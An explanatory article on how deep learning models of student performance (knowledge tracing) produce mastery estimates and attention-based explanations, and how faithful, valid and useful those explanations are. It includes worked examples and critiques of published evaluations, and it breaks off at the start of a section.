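# Interpretability of deep learning student-performance models: how their explanations work, how they are checked, and what they can support in school decisions

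## Predicting a student's next answer, and what counts as explaining it

Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows from their right and wrong answers to a sequence of exercises, in order to predict the next answer. Tutoring software uses it to choose the next exercise and to decide when a student has practised a topic long enough to move on. Abdelrahman, Wang and Nunes (2022), in *Knowledge Tracing*, date the idea to a 1986 technical report on tutoring systems. For most of the time since, researchers used small statistical models in which every number had a stated meaning. In 2015 they began using neural networks, which can exploit patterns that nobody wrote into them. But the numbers inside a neural network have no stated meaning, so a teacher cannot inspect them to find out why the software expects a student to fail. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge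 Tracing*, reviewed 57 papers on this problem and found that research on it had grown markedly since 2019.

### The task

A student's record is an ordered list of exercises, each marked 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The model takes this list, along with the next exercise, and returns the probability that the student will get that exercise right. Some systems add response times or the use of hints, but most research uses the marks alone.

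Exercises also have labels for the concepts they require, usually assigned by a human expert. For example, subtracting 1/3 from 3/4 might be labeled "Subtracting fractions". One exercise may require several concepts, which causes problems.

People want such a model to predict a student's next answer and to estimate what the student knows. Only the prediction is easy to check, because the student's answers are recorded and their knowledge isn't. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing*, complain that some researchers treat the task as pure prediction, when predicting answers is only the most popular way to evaluate the knowledge estimate. The distinction matters because a model can predict answers well and still estimate the student's knowledge poorly.

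### Bayesian knowledge tracing by hand

Abdelrahman and colleagues credit Corbett and Anderson with the first version of Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. It remains the best place to start, since anyone can work it on paper. The model handles each concept separately and assumes that a student either has mastered the concept or has not. Nobody can observe which, so the model carries a probability of mastery and revises it after every answer. Four parameters govern the revision:

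- initial mastery, the probability that a student knows the concept before the first exercise (here 0.40);
- slip, the probability that a student who knows the concept answers wrongly anyway (0.10);
- guess, the probability that a student who does not know it answers correctly (0.20);
- the learning rate, the probability that a student who does not know it picks it up in the course of one exercise (0.15).

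The probability that the student knows the concept and does not slip is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The probability that the student does not know it but guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The model therefore predicts a right first answer with probability 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48.

If the answer is right, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of mastery as the share of that 0.48 that comes from knowing the concept, which is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. A student who had not yet mastered the concept may also have learned it from the exercise, so the estimate then rises to q + (1 − q) × 0.15, where q is the probability of mastery just after the answer. With q = 0.75, the new estimate is about 0.79.

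Suppose the next answer is wrong. The probability that the student knew the skill but slipped was 0.7875 × 0.10 = 0.079, and the probability that the student did not know it and failed to guess was 0.2125 × 0.80 = 0.170. Given the wrong answer, the probability that the student knew the skill is therefore 0.079 / 0.249, or about 0.32. The learning step raises it to 0.42.

| Exercise | Mastery before | Predicted chance of a right answer | Answer | Mastery after Bayes' rule | Mastery after the learning step |
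|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | right | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.75 | wrong | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 | | | |

Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) print the learning step as q + 0.15 × q in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, so readers who check these figures against that paper will get different ones. The printed step must be a misprint, because it would give a student at q = 0.95 a probability of 1.09. Their formula for wrong answers also has a stray term, which a later formula in the paper leaves out. Liu and colleagues and Abdelrahman and colleagues both give the standard form.

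The mastery estimate falls from 0.79 to 0.42 because the wrong answer makes the earlier right one more likely to have been a lucky guess. The fall does not represent forgetting, since in the standard model a student who has mastered a concept keeps it for good. A reader can work this out from the model's four parameters, and can also see how much the estimate depends on them. Had the second answer been right, the estimate would have reached 0.952, just above the 0.95 that, according to Bai and colleagues, counts as mastery. If the guess parameter, which is fitted to other students' data, were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the same two right answers would give only 0.84, and the student would not count as having mastered the concept.

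This readability depends on strong assumptions, which Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) list in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*: knowledge is all or nothing, only knowledge of the one concept affects the answer, and the concept behind each exercise is known in advance. The model also discards the order in which a student moved between concepts. In its standard form, it gives every student the same starting point and learning rate. Abdelrahman and colleagues point out that it may therefore underestimate how well stronger students learn and overestimate how well weaker students do.

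### Deep knowledge tracing

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) dropped most of these assumptions. Its model, usually abbreviated DKT, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. It takes in a student's whole history, with all concepts mixed together.

First, the program turns each answer into a vector. With M exercise labels, the vector has 2M positions, one for each combination of a label and a mark (right or wrong). The position for the student's answer is 1 and the rest are 0. With three labels (fractions, slopes and square roots), a right answer on fractions might be 1 0 0 0 0 0 and a wrong one 0 0 0 1 0 0. For datasets with too many exercises for this, Piech and colleagues gave each combination a fixed random vector instead.

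Next, the network combines the new vector x with its previous hidden state h, the vector of numbers in which it summarises the student's history:

h(t) = tanh( A·x(t) + B·h(t−1) + b )

A and B are tables of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Piech and colleagues used a hidden state of 200 numbers. Their best-known results come from a more complex variant, the long short-term memory network, in which gates control how long each number persists.

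Finally, the network computes one probability per label:

y(t) = σ( C·h(t) + c )

Here σ maps each value to a number between 0 and 1. If the next exercise is on slopes, the entry for slopes is the prediction. Training compares only that entry with the mark the student got, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error over many thousands of answers.

Piech and colleagues plotted these outputs for one student over 50 exercises on Khan Academy, an online learning site. She answers two square-root problems correctly, misses one on finding an x-intercept, and then works through intercepts and graphs while the predicted probabilities for six exercise types rise and fall. Their caption describes her as seeming to master the intercepts and then having trouble transferring that knowledge to graphing. The curves show only the predicted chance of a right answer, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates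 mastery separately (0.79 in the example, where the chance of a right answer is 0.75). *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) describes the deep model as giving no estimate of latent knowledge, and builds one afterwards by averaging a student's predicted probabilities over the exercises for each concept.

Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, show why no single number in the hidden state can serve as the mastery estimate. They write the prediction for a concept k as σ(h·v + w), where h is the hidden state, v is a vector belonging to the concept, and w is a constant. The product h·v multiplies each number in the hidden state by its counterpart in v and adds up the results, so every number can contribute to the prediction for every concept.

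A toy network can illustrate this with two numbers in its hidden state, where real models have 200. Its state is (0.8, −0.4), the vector for fractions is (1, −1), the vector for slopes is (−1, 2), and both constants are zero. The sum for fractions is 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77, and the sum for slopes is −1.6, which gives 0.17. Lowering the first number in the state from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the prediction for fractions to 0.65 and raises the one for slopes to 0.27, so that number is not a measure of knowledge of either fractions or slopes. A different state, (0.4, −0.8), gives the same probability for fractions as the original state, 0.77.

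Vie and Kashima cite a result that makes the hidden state look even less like a record of knowledge. Ding and Larson (2019) left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting weights, trained only the rest, and still got strong predictions. Apparently much of the predictive power comes from the last layer, which can predict answers from an almost arbitrary encoding of the student's history.

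Piech and colleagues wrote that their model "allows straightforward interpretation", while Khajah and colleagues called its parameters near-impossible to interpret. The two groups were looking at different things. Piech and colleagues studied the trained network's outputs, which one can do for any history one feeds it. Khajah and colleagues were referring to the network's weights. It has about 250,000 of them for 50 concepts, whereas the Bayesian model has 200 parameters, each with a name.

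### How good the predictions are

The usual score for these models is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a model's predictions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three right answers, and 0.6 and 0.3 for two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

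AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If every prediction were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.83, although a student with a 90% chance of success would now appear to have a 45% chance. A school that sets a cut-off needs to know that a predicted 0.8 means success eight times in ten, and a high AUC does not guarantee this.

The score also depends on whether answers from all concepts are pooled. If they are, a model scores higher just for ranking easy concepts above hard ones. Scoring each concept separately and averaging the results removes this advantage, and gives a concept with a handful of answers as much weight as one with thousands. Khajah and colleagues found signs that the 2015 paper had scored its own model by pooling and the Bayesian one by a procedure that gives lower scores.

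Most of these comparisons use data from ASSISTments, an online tutor for school mathematics. Its team has released several datasets, named after school years, and E-TRIALS's *Publications Using Public Datasets*, which the team maintains, lists more than 70 papers on the 2009–10 data alone. In that dataset, according to ASSISTments, a question counts as wrong if the student asks for a hint or has the problem broken into steps. The software ends an assignment once a student gets three questions in a row right, so every completed assignment ends in three right answers. The team also found duplicated records in the original file and issued a corrected one. The dataset's size differs from paper to paper. Piech and colleagues worked with 15,931 students and about 526,000 answers, while Vie and Kashima worked with 4,217 students and about 347,000 answers.

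Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for their neural network on the 2009–10 data, against 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing and 0.69 for the best earlier result. These figures established the field's reputation, but later work found a much smaller advantage. Khajah and colleagues re-ran the plain Bayesian model on the same data split and got 0.73. Adding forgetting to the model raised this to 0.83. Across four datasets, a Bayesian model that included forgetting, differences in student ability and automatic grouping of exercises did about as well on average as the neural network.

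Another part of the 0.86 came from exercises with several concepts. Deep knowledge tracing in its basic form accepts one concept at a time, so researchers often split an exercise with two concepts into two rows with the same mark. If the evaluation feeds in the first row before asking for a prediction on the second, the input already contains the answer. *pyKT* (2022), a benchmark of neural models for knowledge tracing, reproduced this faulty procedure on purpose. Deep knowledge tracing then scored an AUC of 0.826 on the 2009–10 data, but the fault had inflated that score by 0.084, and the correct figure is about 0.74. On two other datasets, the inflation for the same model was below 0.01. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (2025) still reports inflated scores for deep knowledge tracing, especially where exercises have many concepts.

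Whether an opaque model is more accurate therefore depends on the data. On Vie and Kashima's ASSISTments data, a logistic regression scored 0.748 and deep knowledge tracing scored 0.701. The regression is a weighted sum of the exercise, its concepts and the student's past successes and failures. Khalid and colleagues report that Gervet and colleagues (2020) found such regressions most accurate on small datasets and deep knowledge tracing most accurate on large ones. For a school with a few hundred students, a readable model may predict as well as an opaque one.

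### What counts as explaining a prediction

Khalid and colleagues call a model interpretable if it gives an explicit estimate of the student's ability on each concept at each step. By this definition, Bayesian knowledge tracing is interpretable but basic deep knowledge tracing is not. The definition is easy to apply, but it requires only that the estimates exist. A model could meet it with estimates that are only weakly related to the student's actual ability, or even to the model's own predictions.

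Explanations are either built-in or post-hoc. A built-in explanation uses quantities that the model needs to compute its prediction, such as the mastery probability in the Bayesian model. In some neural models, these include attention weights, the numbers by which the model multiplies each item of the history when it combines them into a prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the finished model. It may be an attribution, which scores how much each past answer raised or lowered the prediction, or a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed history for which the model would have predicted something else. In an early post-hoc procedure, Piech and colleagues gave the trained network a single right answer on one exercise, noted the predicted success on every other exercise, and drew a map of which exercises seem to prepare students for which others.

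Built-in explanations show a quantity that the network uses in its calculation, but that quantity may not reflect how much a past answer affected the prediction. A network can give the answer a large weight and then cancel its effect in the next step. The source of an explanation therefore doesn't determine whether it is good, and "good" can mean three things here.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determines the model's prediction. A mastery estimate is valid to the extent that it agrees with independent evidence of what the student knows. An explanation is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it.

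If the student whose mastery estimate fell from 0.79 to 0.42 knew how to do the second exercise but pressed the hint button to check a definition, the software would still have recorded a wrong answer. Her teacher would see "Fractions: 0.42, down from 0.79 because of a wrong answer on exercise 2". This accurately explains the model's estimate, which would have stayed at 0.79 without that answer, but it is false as an account of the student. A teacher who sees only that line may set practice she does not need. Seeing the hint as well would let the teacher ignore the drop.

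An explanation can also be right about the student but wrong about the model. Suppose a network predicts failure on fractions only because a student's last few answers, all on square roots, were wrong. A separate program attaches the reason "weak in fractions", and the student happens to be weak in fractions. That weakness is not why the network predicted failure, so the same explanation will mislead when a student who is strong in fractions gets several square-root questions wrong.

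Faithfulness, validity and usefulness each need a different kind of test. Researchers can check faithfulness without students present, by altering an answer history and seeing how the prediction changes. Checking validity requires a separate measure of knowledge, such as a written test, and checking usefulness requires people to make decisions using the explanations. AUC measures none of these properties. Bai and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, which helps explain why so many papers treat a good AUC and a persuasive picture as enough.

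How much each property matters depends on who is asking. A student wants to know what to practise next, and needs enough detail to catch a mistake like the recorded hint. Her teacher has to decide whether to move her on, help her or overrule the software. For both, validity matters most, and the network's inner workings matter mainly when the estimate looks wrong. A school choosing a product, or considering using its scores for placement, learns little from the explanation of one prediction. It needs to know how often the estimates are wrong across many students, and for which students. An auditor, perhaps checking whether a school has met a legal duty to give reasons, has to establish what produced a particular result. A plausible reason that played no part in the prediction is worse for the auditor than no reason, because it ends the search for the real one.

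## Estimating mastery concept by concept

Deep knowledge tracing represents a student's whole history as one vector, and no part of that vector is assigned to a particular concept, such as fractions or slopes. In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Ding and Larson (2021) gave a trained network an imaginary student who answered 100 questions on a single concept correctly, and repeated this with other concepts. The network's internal values differed between concepts at first but ended up nearly the same. After 20 correct answers on one concept, the network put the chance of success on most of the others above 0.5. Ding and Larson concluded that it was probably tracking general ability rather than mastery of each concept.

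One remedy is to give each concept its own vector and let each answer change mainly the vectors of the concepts the exercise requires. A program can then try to estimate mastery of each concept from its vector.

### Keys and values

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2016) built a network of this kind in *Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing*. It has a fixed number of slots, each meant to track one concept, and each slot holds two vectors, a key and a value. The key identifies the concept, is the same for every student, and stays fixed after training. The value describes one student's mastery of the concept. All students start with the same values, and the network updates each student's values after every answer.

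When an exercise comes up, the network converts its label into a vector k and compares k with each key K(i) through the product k·K(i). A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1:

w(i) = exp( k·K(i) ) / Σ exp( k·K(j) ), summing over all slots j

In the read step, the network adds up the values V(i) in proportion to these weights:

r = Σ w(i)·V(i)

The vector r summarises what the student knows that bears on this exercise. Exercises on the same concept can differ in difficulty, so the network joins r to k before it makes the prediction p:

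f = tanh( W₁·[r, k] + b₁ )

p = σ( W₂·f + b₂ )

Once the student has answered, the network looks up a vector for the combination of exercise and mark, and computes two more vectors from it. The erase vector e has numbers between 0 and 1, and the add vector a has numbers between −1 and 1. Each slot's value then changes in proportion to its weight:

new V(i) = V(i) × ( 1 − w(i)·e ) + w(i)·a

Suppose one number in the fractions slot is 0.50, the matching entries of e and a are 0.5 and 0.6, and the exercise gives fractions a weight of 0.8. Erasing leaves 0.50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.30, and adding brings it to 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78. The matching number in the slopes slot is also 0.50, but slopes has a weight of only 0.2, so the same e and a change it to 0.45 and then to 0.57. A slot with a weight of zero would not change.

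Zhang and colleagues found that this design predicted answers slightly better than deep knowledge tracing on one simulated dataset and three real ones.

| Dataset | Students | Exercise labels | AUC, deep knowledge tracing | AUC, key-value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-5 (simulated) | 4,000 | 50 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 4,151 | 110 | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 19,840 | 100 | 0.725 | 0.727 |
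| Statics 2011 (college engineering) | 333 | 1,223 | 0.802 | 0.828 |

A network with a single memory table instead of separate keys and values did worse than deep knowledge tracing on all three real datasets. Separating keys from values therefore seems to matter, although the gain on the 2015 data is negligible. The 2009–10 scores may be too high, since 0.805 is well above the corrected pyKT figure for deep knowledge tracing. The results do support the claim that a network can keep separate states without losing accuracy.

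### What a slot stands for

Researchers choose how many slots the key-value network has but do not assign concepts to them. Training determines what each slot holds. Zhang and colleagues presented this as an advantage because the network can group exercises without labels from a human expert.

The grouping was tested on the simulated data, where each of 50 exercises belonged to one of five hidden concepts. With five slots, every exercise put nearly all its weight on one slot, and the groups matched the hidden concepts perfectly. With 50 slots, assigning each exercise to its heaviest slot gave a match of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the 2009–10 ASSISTments data, the network sorted 110 exercise labels into ten groups. One sensible group contained ordering fractions, ordering integers, ordering positive decimals and ordering real numbers, but there was no correct grouping to compare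 it with. The simulated students are also an easy case, because the program that produced their answers used five distinct concepts, and school mathematics may not divide so cleanly.

Ding and Larson examined the memory slots of a key-value network trained on EdNet, a much larger set of student answers. A given question changed the same slots whether the answer was right or wrong, as it should if those slots represent what the question requires. The number of slots made little difference to accuracy as long as there were not too few, so accuracy can't be used to determine how many concepts there are. They then compared a question tagged 77 with a question tagged both 77 and 179. If slots represented the experts' concepts, the second question should have changed all the slots that the first one did, plus some others, but this did not happen at any memory size they tried.

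That test was hard for the network because Ding and Larson had turned every combination of tags into a new label, so nothing in the input indicated that the two questions shared a tag. The network would have had to discover the connection from the answers. Still, a teacher who reads "concept 12" on a chart needs to know what it is, and the network does not name it. *AlignKT* (2025) similarly argues that designs like this one have done little to make knowledge tracing more interpretable, because the slots start from random numbers and get their content in training.

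### Exercise-aware Knowledge Tracing

*EKT* (Exercise-aware Knowledge Tracing; Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) keeps one slot per concept and adds the wording of the exercises as an input. In one of the paper's example exercises, students find the range of f(x) = x² − 2x + 2 when x lies between 0 and 3. In another, they find where a graph crosses the y-axis. Both have the label "Function", so a model that receives only labels treats them as the same exercise.

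EKT first turns the exercise text into numbers. A program splits formulas into symbols, so that √(x − 1) becomes a root sign, brackets, x, a minus sign and 1, and gives each word or symbol a vector of 50 numbers. A recurrent network then goes through the text forwards and backwards, producing a new vector for each word or symbol that reflects the text on both sides of it. The program keeps the largest number at each position across all these new vectors, which gives the exercise encoding x, a vector of 200 numbers.

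The program doubles the length of the vector to record whether the answer was right. A right answer becomes x followed by 200 zeros, and a wrong answer becomes 200 zeros followed by x. This combined vector, written x̃ below, lets the network learn separate effects for success and failure on the same exercise.

The concept weights, which Liu and colleagues call β, come from the label alone. The network turns the label into a vector v of 25 numbers and compares it with a stored vector M(i) for each of the 37 concepts, using the same softmax as before:

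β(i) = exp( v·M(i) ) / Σ exp( v·M(j) )

Liu and colleagues considered a simpler rule, in which the concept on the label gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. They rejected it because concepts within a subject are related, and practising one may improve another.

The student's knowledge is a table H with one column of 100 numbers for each concept. After an answer, a long short-term memory network updates every column:

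new H(i) = LSTM( β(i)·x̃, H(i) )

In EKT, β scales only the input. A concept with a β near zero receives almost no new information, but the network still runs its update on the old state and can change it. This differs from the key-value network, where a slot with a weight of zero stays the same. For example, if the gate that controls how much of a stored number is kept is at 0.9 and nothing new comes in, a stored 0.50 falls to 0.45 after one exercise and to about 0.30 after five. A student's geometry state may therefore drift while she practises probability. This drift might imitate forgetting, or it might be a side effect of the arithmetic.

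To predict the answer to a new exercise with encoding x, EKT mixes the columns according to that exercise's concept weights, joins the mixture to x, and passes both through two layers:

s = Σ β(i)·H(i)

y = ReLU( W₃·[s, x] + b₃ )

prediction = σ( W₄·y + b₄ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Liu and colleagues also built a version called EKTA, which replaces each current state with an attention-weighted sum of the student's past states. The weights depend on how closely each past exercise resembles the new one.

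### Reading out a mastery estimate

The columns of H are still only lists of 100 numbers. To get one mastery estimate per concept, Liu and colleagues adapted a procedure from Zhang and colleagues that reuses the trained prediction layers. It selects the state of one concept, as though β were 1 for that concept and 0 for the rest, and replaces the exercise encoding with zeros:

y(i) = ReLU( W₃·[H(i), 0] + b₃ )

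mastery(i) = σ( W₄·y(i) + b₄ )

This requires no retraining. A prediction depends on the student's knowledge and on the exercise, so removing the exercise should leave the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had set the weights on the exercise to zero instead of the exercise itself, which is equivalent because the product is zero either way.

This example uses invented values and two concepts, Function and Probability, with every encoding and state reduced to a single number. A student correctly answers a Function exercise whose encoding is 0.6. Comparing the exercise's label with the two stored concept vectors gives 2.2 and 0, which softmax turns into a β of 0.9 for Function and 0.1 for Probability. The combined vector for a right answer is (0.6, 0). Multiplied by each β, it gives the Function state (0.54, 0) and the Probability state (0.06, 0). Suppose the update then moves Function from 0.5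 to 0.8 and Probability from −0.5 to −0.4.

The next exercise is also on Function and has an encoding of 0.5. The toy prediction layers are y = ReLU(s − x + 1) and σ(2y − 2).

| Result wanted | State fed in | Exercise encoding | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer on the next exercise | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.68 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Mastery of Function | 0.8 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.83 |
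| Mastery of Probability | −0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The student has a mastery estimate of 0.83 for Function but only a 59% chance of answering the next Function exercise correctly. Most of the gap comes from the exercise encoding, and the rest comes from the small share of Probability in the mixture. The readout looks reasonable so far.

The readout sets the exercise encoding x to zero, but no real exercise has that encoding. Suppose every real exercise in the toy data has an encoding of 0.3 or more, and a second network also computes z = ReLU(0.5 − s − 5x) and outputs σ(2y + 3z − 2). Because the states lie between −1 and 1, z is zero for every real exercise, and the two networks make exactly the same predictions. When the readout sets x to zero, z is still zero for Function but becomes 0.9 for Probability. The second network's mastery estimate for Probability is therefore 0.87, compared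 with 0.31 from the first. No amount of data on real exercises could show which estimate is right.

Liu and colleagues report no test of the readout at zero, so it is unknown whether anything this extreme happens in EKT. There is reason to worry, though, because each of the 200 numbers in a real encoding is the largest found across the whole text, which averages 27 words and symbols. Most of them are therefore probably above zero, and if so, a vector of all zeros would be unlike any exercise in the training data.

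In EKTA, the mastery readout also gives the prediction layers an input unlike those they were trained on. It feeds in a single state, whereas the layers were trained on attention-weighted sums of past states. The weights do not have to add up to 1, so with 30 past exercises and an average weight of 0.5, the sum may be about 15 times the size of a single state.

EKT's mastery estimates are closer to a post-hoc explanation than a built-in one. EKT uses the columns of H to make its predictions, so those columns can form the basis of a built-in explanation. But the mastery estimates play no part in the predictions and are computed from the network only after it has been trained.

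A safer way to estimate mastery of a concept is to hold the student's state fixed, feed in every real exercise on the concept, and average the predictions. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* did something similar for the older model. The average has a clear meaning, the expected share of right answers on those exercises, and it uses only the kind of exercise encodings the network was trained on. But it would depend on which exercises the software contains, so mastery of Function will look high if most Function exercises are easy.

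### The data and the predictions

Liu and colleagues trained EKT on mathematics records from Zhixue, an online learning system for high-school students in China. iFLYTEK, which employed two of the paper's authors, supplied the data. The full set had about 68 million records from 1.1 million students. After removing students with fewer than ten exercises and exercises that nobody had attempted, Liu and colleagues had 5,596,075 records from 84,909 students, covering 15,045 exercises and 37 concepts.

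That is a lot of data for training a network, but it includes little about any one student. The average student had 66 records. Since each exercise covers slightly more than one concept, an even spread over the 37 concepts would give about two answers per concept. Students do not practice evenly, so some concepts have many more answers and others have none. For concepts with no answers, the network can estimate mastery only from the shared starting state and what it carries over from related concepts.

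The concepts are also broad. Experts arranged them in a three-level tree, and EKT tracks only the top level. "Function" has seven subdivisions and, below those, 46 smaller topics such as domain and range, so a low estimate for "Function" gives a teacher little idea of what to teach next.

EKT predicted students' answers better than every model Liu and colleagues compared it with, including Bayesian knowledge tracing, deep knowledge tracing and the key-value network. They trained the models on the first 60 to 90 per cent of each student's record and tested them on the remainder. The advantage was larger for exercises that had not appeared in training, where a model that uses the exercise text has more information than one that uses only labels.

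EKT also beat a model from the same group that reads the exercise text but keeps a single state for the whole student. Liu and colleagues took this as support for tracking concepts separately. But the single-state model did not receive the concept labels, so the labels may account for some or all of the difference. Giving both models the labels would have shown how much of the difference came from tracking concepts separately.

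EKT's score depends little on knowing the student. It reached an AUC of about 0.72 on new students' first answers. Without a history, every student has the same starting state, so the network can only rank exercises by how likely students in general are to get them right. Longer histories improved the score.

### One student's chart

The evidence that EKT's mastery estimates are interpretable is a chart of one student. Liu and colleagues took 30 of her exercises on the six concepts she had practised most and plotted EKTA's mastery estimate for each concept after every answer. In general, the estimate for a concept rose when she answered an exercise on it correctly and fell when she didn't. By the end, the chart showed Set and Inequation as well mastered, Solid Geometry, Sequence and Probability as partly mastered, and Function as not mastered.

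The third exercise was an exception. She answered a Function question correctly, but her mastery estimate for Function fell slightly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of records at the beginning, and expect the model to track a student better as her record gets longer.

That may be right, but one chart can't confirm it. Ding and Larson saw something similar in deep knowledge tracing, where several predictions for a student fell after she got her ninth answer right, just as she switched from one concept to another. They found the same kind of behaviour in a small dataset and a large one, so it may have less to do with short records than with how recurrent networks combine their inputs. Bayesian knowledge tracing cannot behave this way as long as the slip and guess probabilities add up to less than 1, because a right answer is then always more likely from a student who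 has mastered the concept. EKT's equations impose no such rule. The readout is another possible cause, since a state could change in a way that raises the predictions for every real Function exercise and still lowers the output at zero.

One could choose between these explanations by counting how often a right answer lowers the estimate across all 84,909 students, and checking whether this happens less as records get longer. Liu and colleagues do not report such a count, but several of them later worked on the problem. In *Monitoring Student Progress for Learning Process-consistent Knowledge Tracing*, Shen, Chen and colleagues criticise most existing methods for pursuing accurate predictions while neglecting whether the knowledge state is consistent with the learning process. In *Tracing Knowledge Instead of Patterns*, Yin, Dai and colleagues (2023) proposed a model meant to give more stable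 knowledge states that depend less on particular patterns of answers.

### Naming the slots

Another weakness of the chart is how its concepts are named. EKT has 37 slots and 37 concepts, but nothing in the training ties a particular slot to a particular concept. Swapping two slots, along with their stored concept vectors and all their weights, would leave every prediction unchanged, so someone has to decide after training which slot represents the concept Function.

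Liu and colleagues propose to label each slot by how its mastery estimate moves. If the estimate rises and falls with a student's marks on Function exercises, they treat the slot as her knowledge of Function. This is a sensible way to look for a label, but if they named the slots in the chart this way, the chart cannot also be evidence that the Function estimate follows the student's performance on Function. With 37 slots to choose from, one may well move in step with the Function marks over a short record even if it stands for something else.

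The concept weights, β, offer a way around this because they depend only on the exercise's label. One can find the slot that gets the most weight for a Function exercise without looking at any student's marks. If most of the weight for each label went to a different slot, the names would be justified before anyone drew a chart. If most of the weight for both Function and Inequation went to the same slot, separate estimates for the two would be misleading. Liu and colleagues rejected a simpler rule that gives a weight of 1 to the concept on the label. That rule would have fixed the slots' names from the start, but it would have ignored the connections between concepts.

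Even a correctly named slot with a well-behaved readout would not show whether the student knows the material. Liu and colleagues compared the mastery estimates only with her marks on the exercises, which the network had already received as input, and not with a separate test or a teacher's judgement. An estimate that rises after right answers and falls after wrong ones fits those marks, but so would a running average of her marks on each concept, which needs no neural network. To be more informative than that average, EKT's estimates would have to match an independent measure of her knowledge more closely.

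More recent designs change how the network produces the estimate. *MOSAIC* (2026) adds three sets of output weights, which convert the student's state directly into estimates for single concepts, clusters of related topics and overall proficiency. It does not need to feed in an artificial exercise, so it avoids the problem with zeros. However, all three estimates come from one shared state, and validating them still requires comparing them with something other than the answers that produced them.

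## Explaining a prediction by similar past exercises

Some networks explain why a student is predicted to get a particular exercise right by citing a similar exercise she solved before. A mastery estimate does not explain individual predictions in this way. Citing past exercises is appealing because teachers also reason from cases, and they can look at the two exercises and judge the comparison for themselves.

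This kind of explanation identifies the past exercise with the largest attention weight as the apparent reason for the prediction. Whether that exercise is the reason depends on how the network sets the weights and what it multiplies by them.

### Weighting the past by similarity

EKTA, the version of EKT with attention, inherited its weights from an earlier network called EERNN (Exercise-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Network), which Su, Liu and colleagues (2018) presented in *Exercise-Enhanced Sequential Modeling for Student Performance Prediction*. EERNN encodes the exercise text much as EKT does, but it keeps a single state for the whole student. After exercise j, a long short-term memory network computes the state h(j) from the exercise encoding x(j), the mark and the previous state. To predict the answer to a new exercise with encoding x, EERNN compares x with every earlier encoding and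 mixes the past states accordingly:

α(j) = cos( x, x(j) )

h_att = Σ α(j)·h(j), summing over all past exercises j

The cosine is the product x·x(j) divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. EERNN then joins h_att to x and passes both through its prediction layers. EKTA applies the same weights to the state of each concept i separately:

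H_att(i) = Σ α(j)·H(j, i)

Su and colleagues added attention because the latest state of a recurrent network may have lost information from early in a long record. Consistent with this, their model predicted about as well without attention, using only the latest state, for students with fewer than 40 past exercises. The version with attention was clearly more accurate only for students with more than about 60.

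### Exercise 20 and exercise 4

In the published example, a student has completed 19 exercises. EERNN predicted that she would get exercise 20 right, and Su and colleagues explain the prediction by exercise 4, which she had answered correctly. Both exercises are on geometry, and exercise 4 is harder. Liu and colleagues repeat the example with EKTA, which gives exercise 4 an even larger weight. They attribute the larger weight to EKTA's use of concept labels. But in both networks the formula for α compares text encodings and contains no labels, so the labels can affect the weight only indirectly, by changing which encodings the network learns.

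The weight does not show that she solved something harder either. The people who wrote the explanation compared the difficulty of the two exercises by reading them. A cosine is symmetric, so exercise 4 would get the same weight in a prediction for exercise 20 as exercise 20 would get in a prediction for exercise 4. But solving the harder exercise is good evidence that a student can solve the easier one, while the reverse is much weaker evidence.

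Liu and colleagues also ran a test across many students. For each exercise to be predicted, they rescaled the weights of the student's past exercises to run from 0 to 1 and sorted those exercises into a low group (up to 0.33), a middle group (up to 0.66) and a high group. They averaged the student's marks within each group, then measured the distance between each group's averages and the student's actual marks on the predicted exercises. For example, if a student's marks on three predicted exercises are 1, 1 and 0, and the high group's averages for them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.37. If the low group's average is 0.6 each time, the distance is about 0.82.

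In both EERNN and EKT, marks in the high group were closest to the later marks and marks in the low group were farthest from them. Liu and colleagues conclude that an exercise with a higher weight contributes more to the prediction. The test cannot support this, because it compares old marks with later marks and would give the same result whatever the network predicted.

The test does support the claim that a student's answers on similar exercises resemble each other, and that the text encodings are good enough to find such exercises. This needs a small caution because Liu and colleagues formed the groups by weight, so the groups may differ in size, and an average over two marks is noisier than one over twenty. Still, the result is plausible, and a teacher could use the software to see how a student handled comparable work. The screen should then call the exercise "similar past work" and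 leave out the word "because".

### What the weight leaves out

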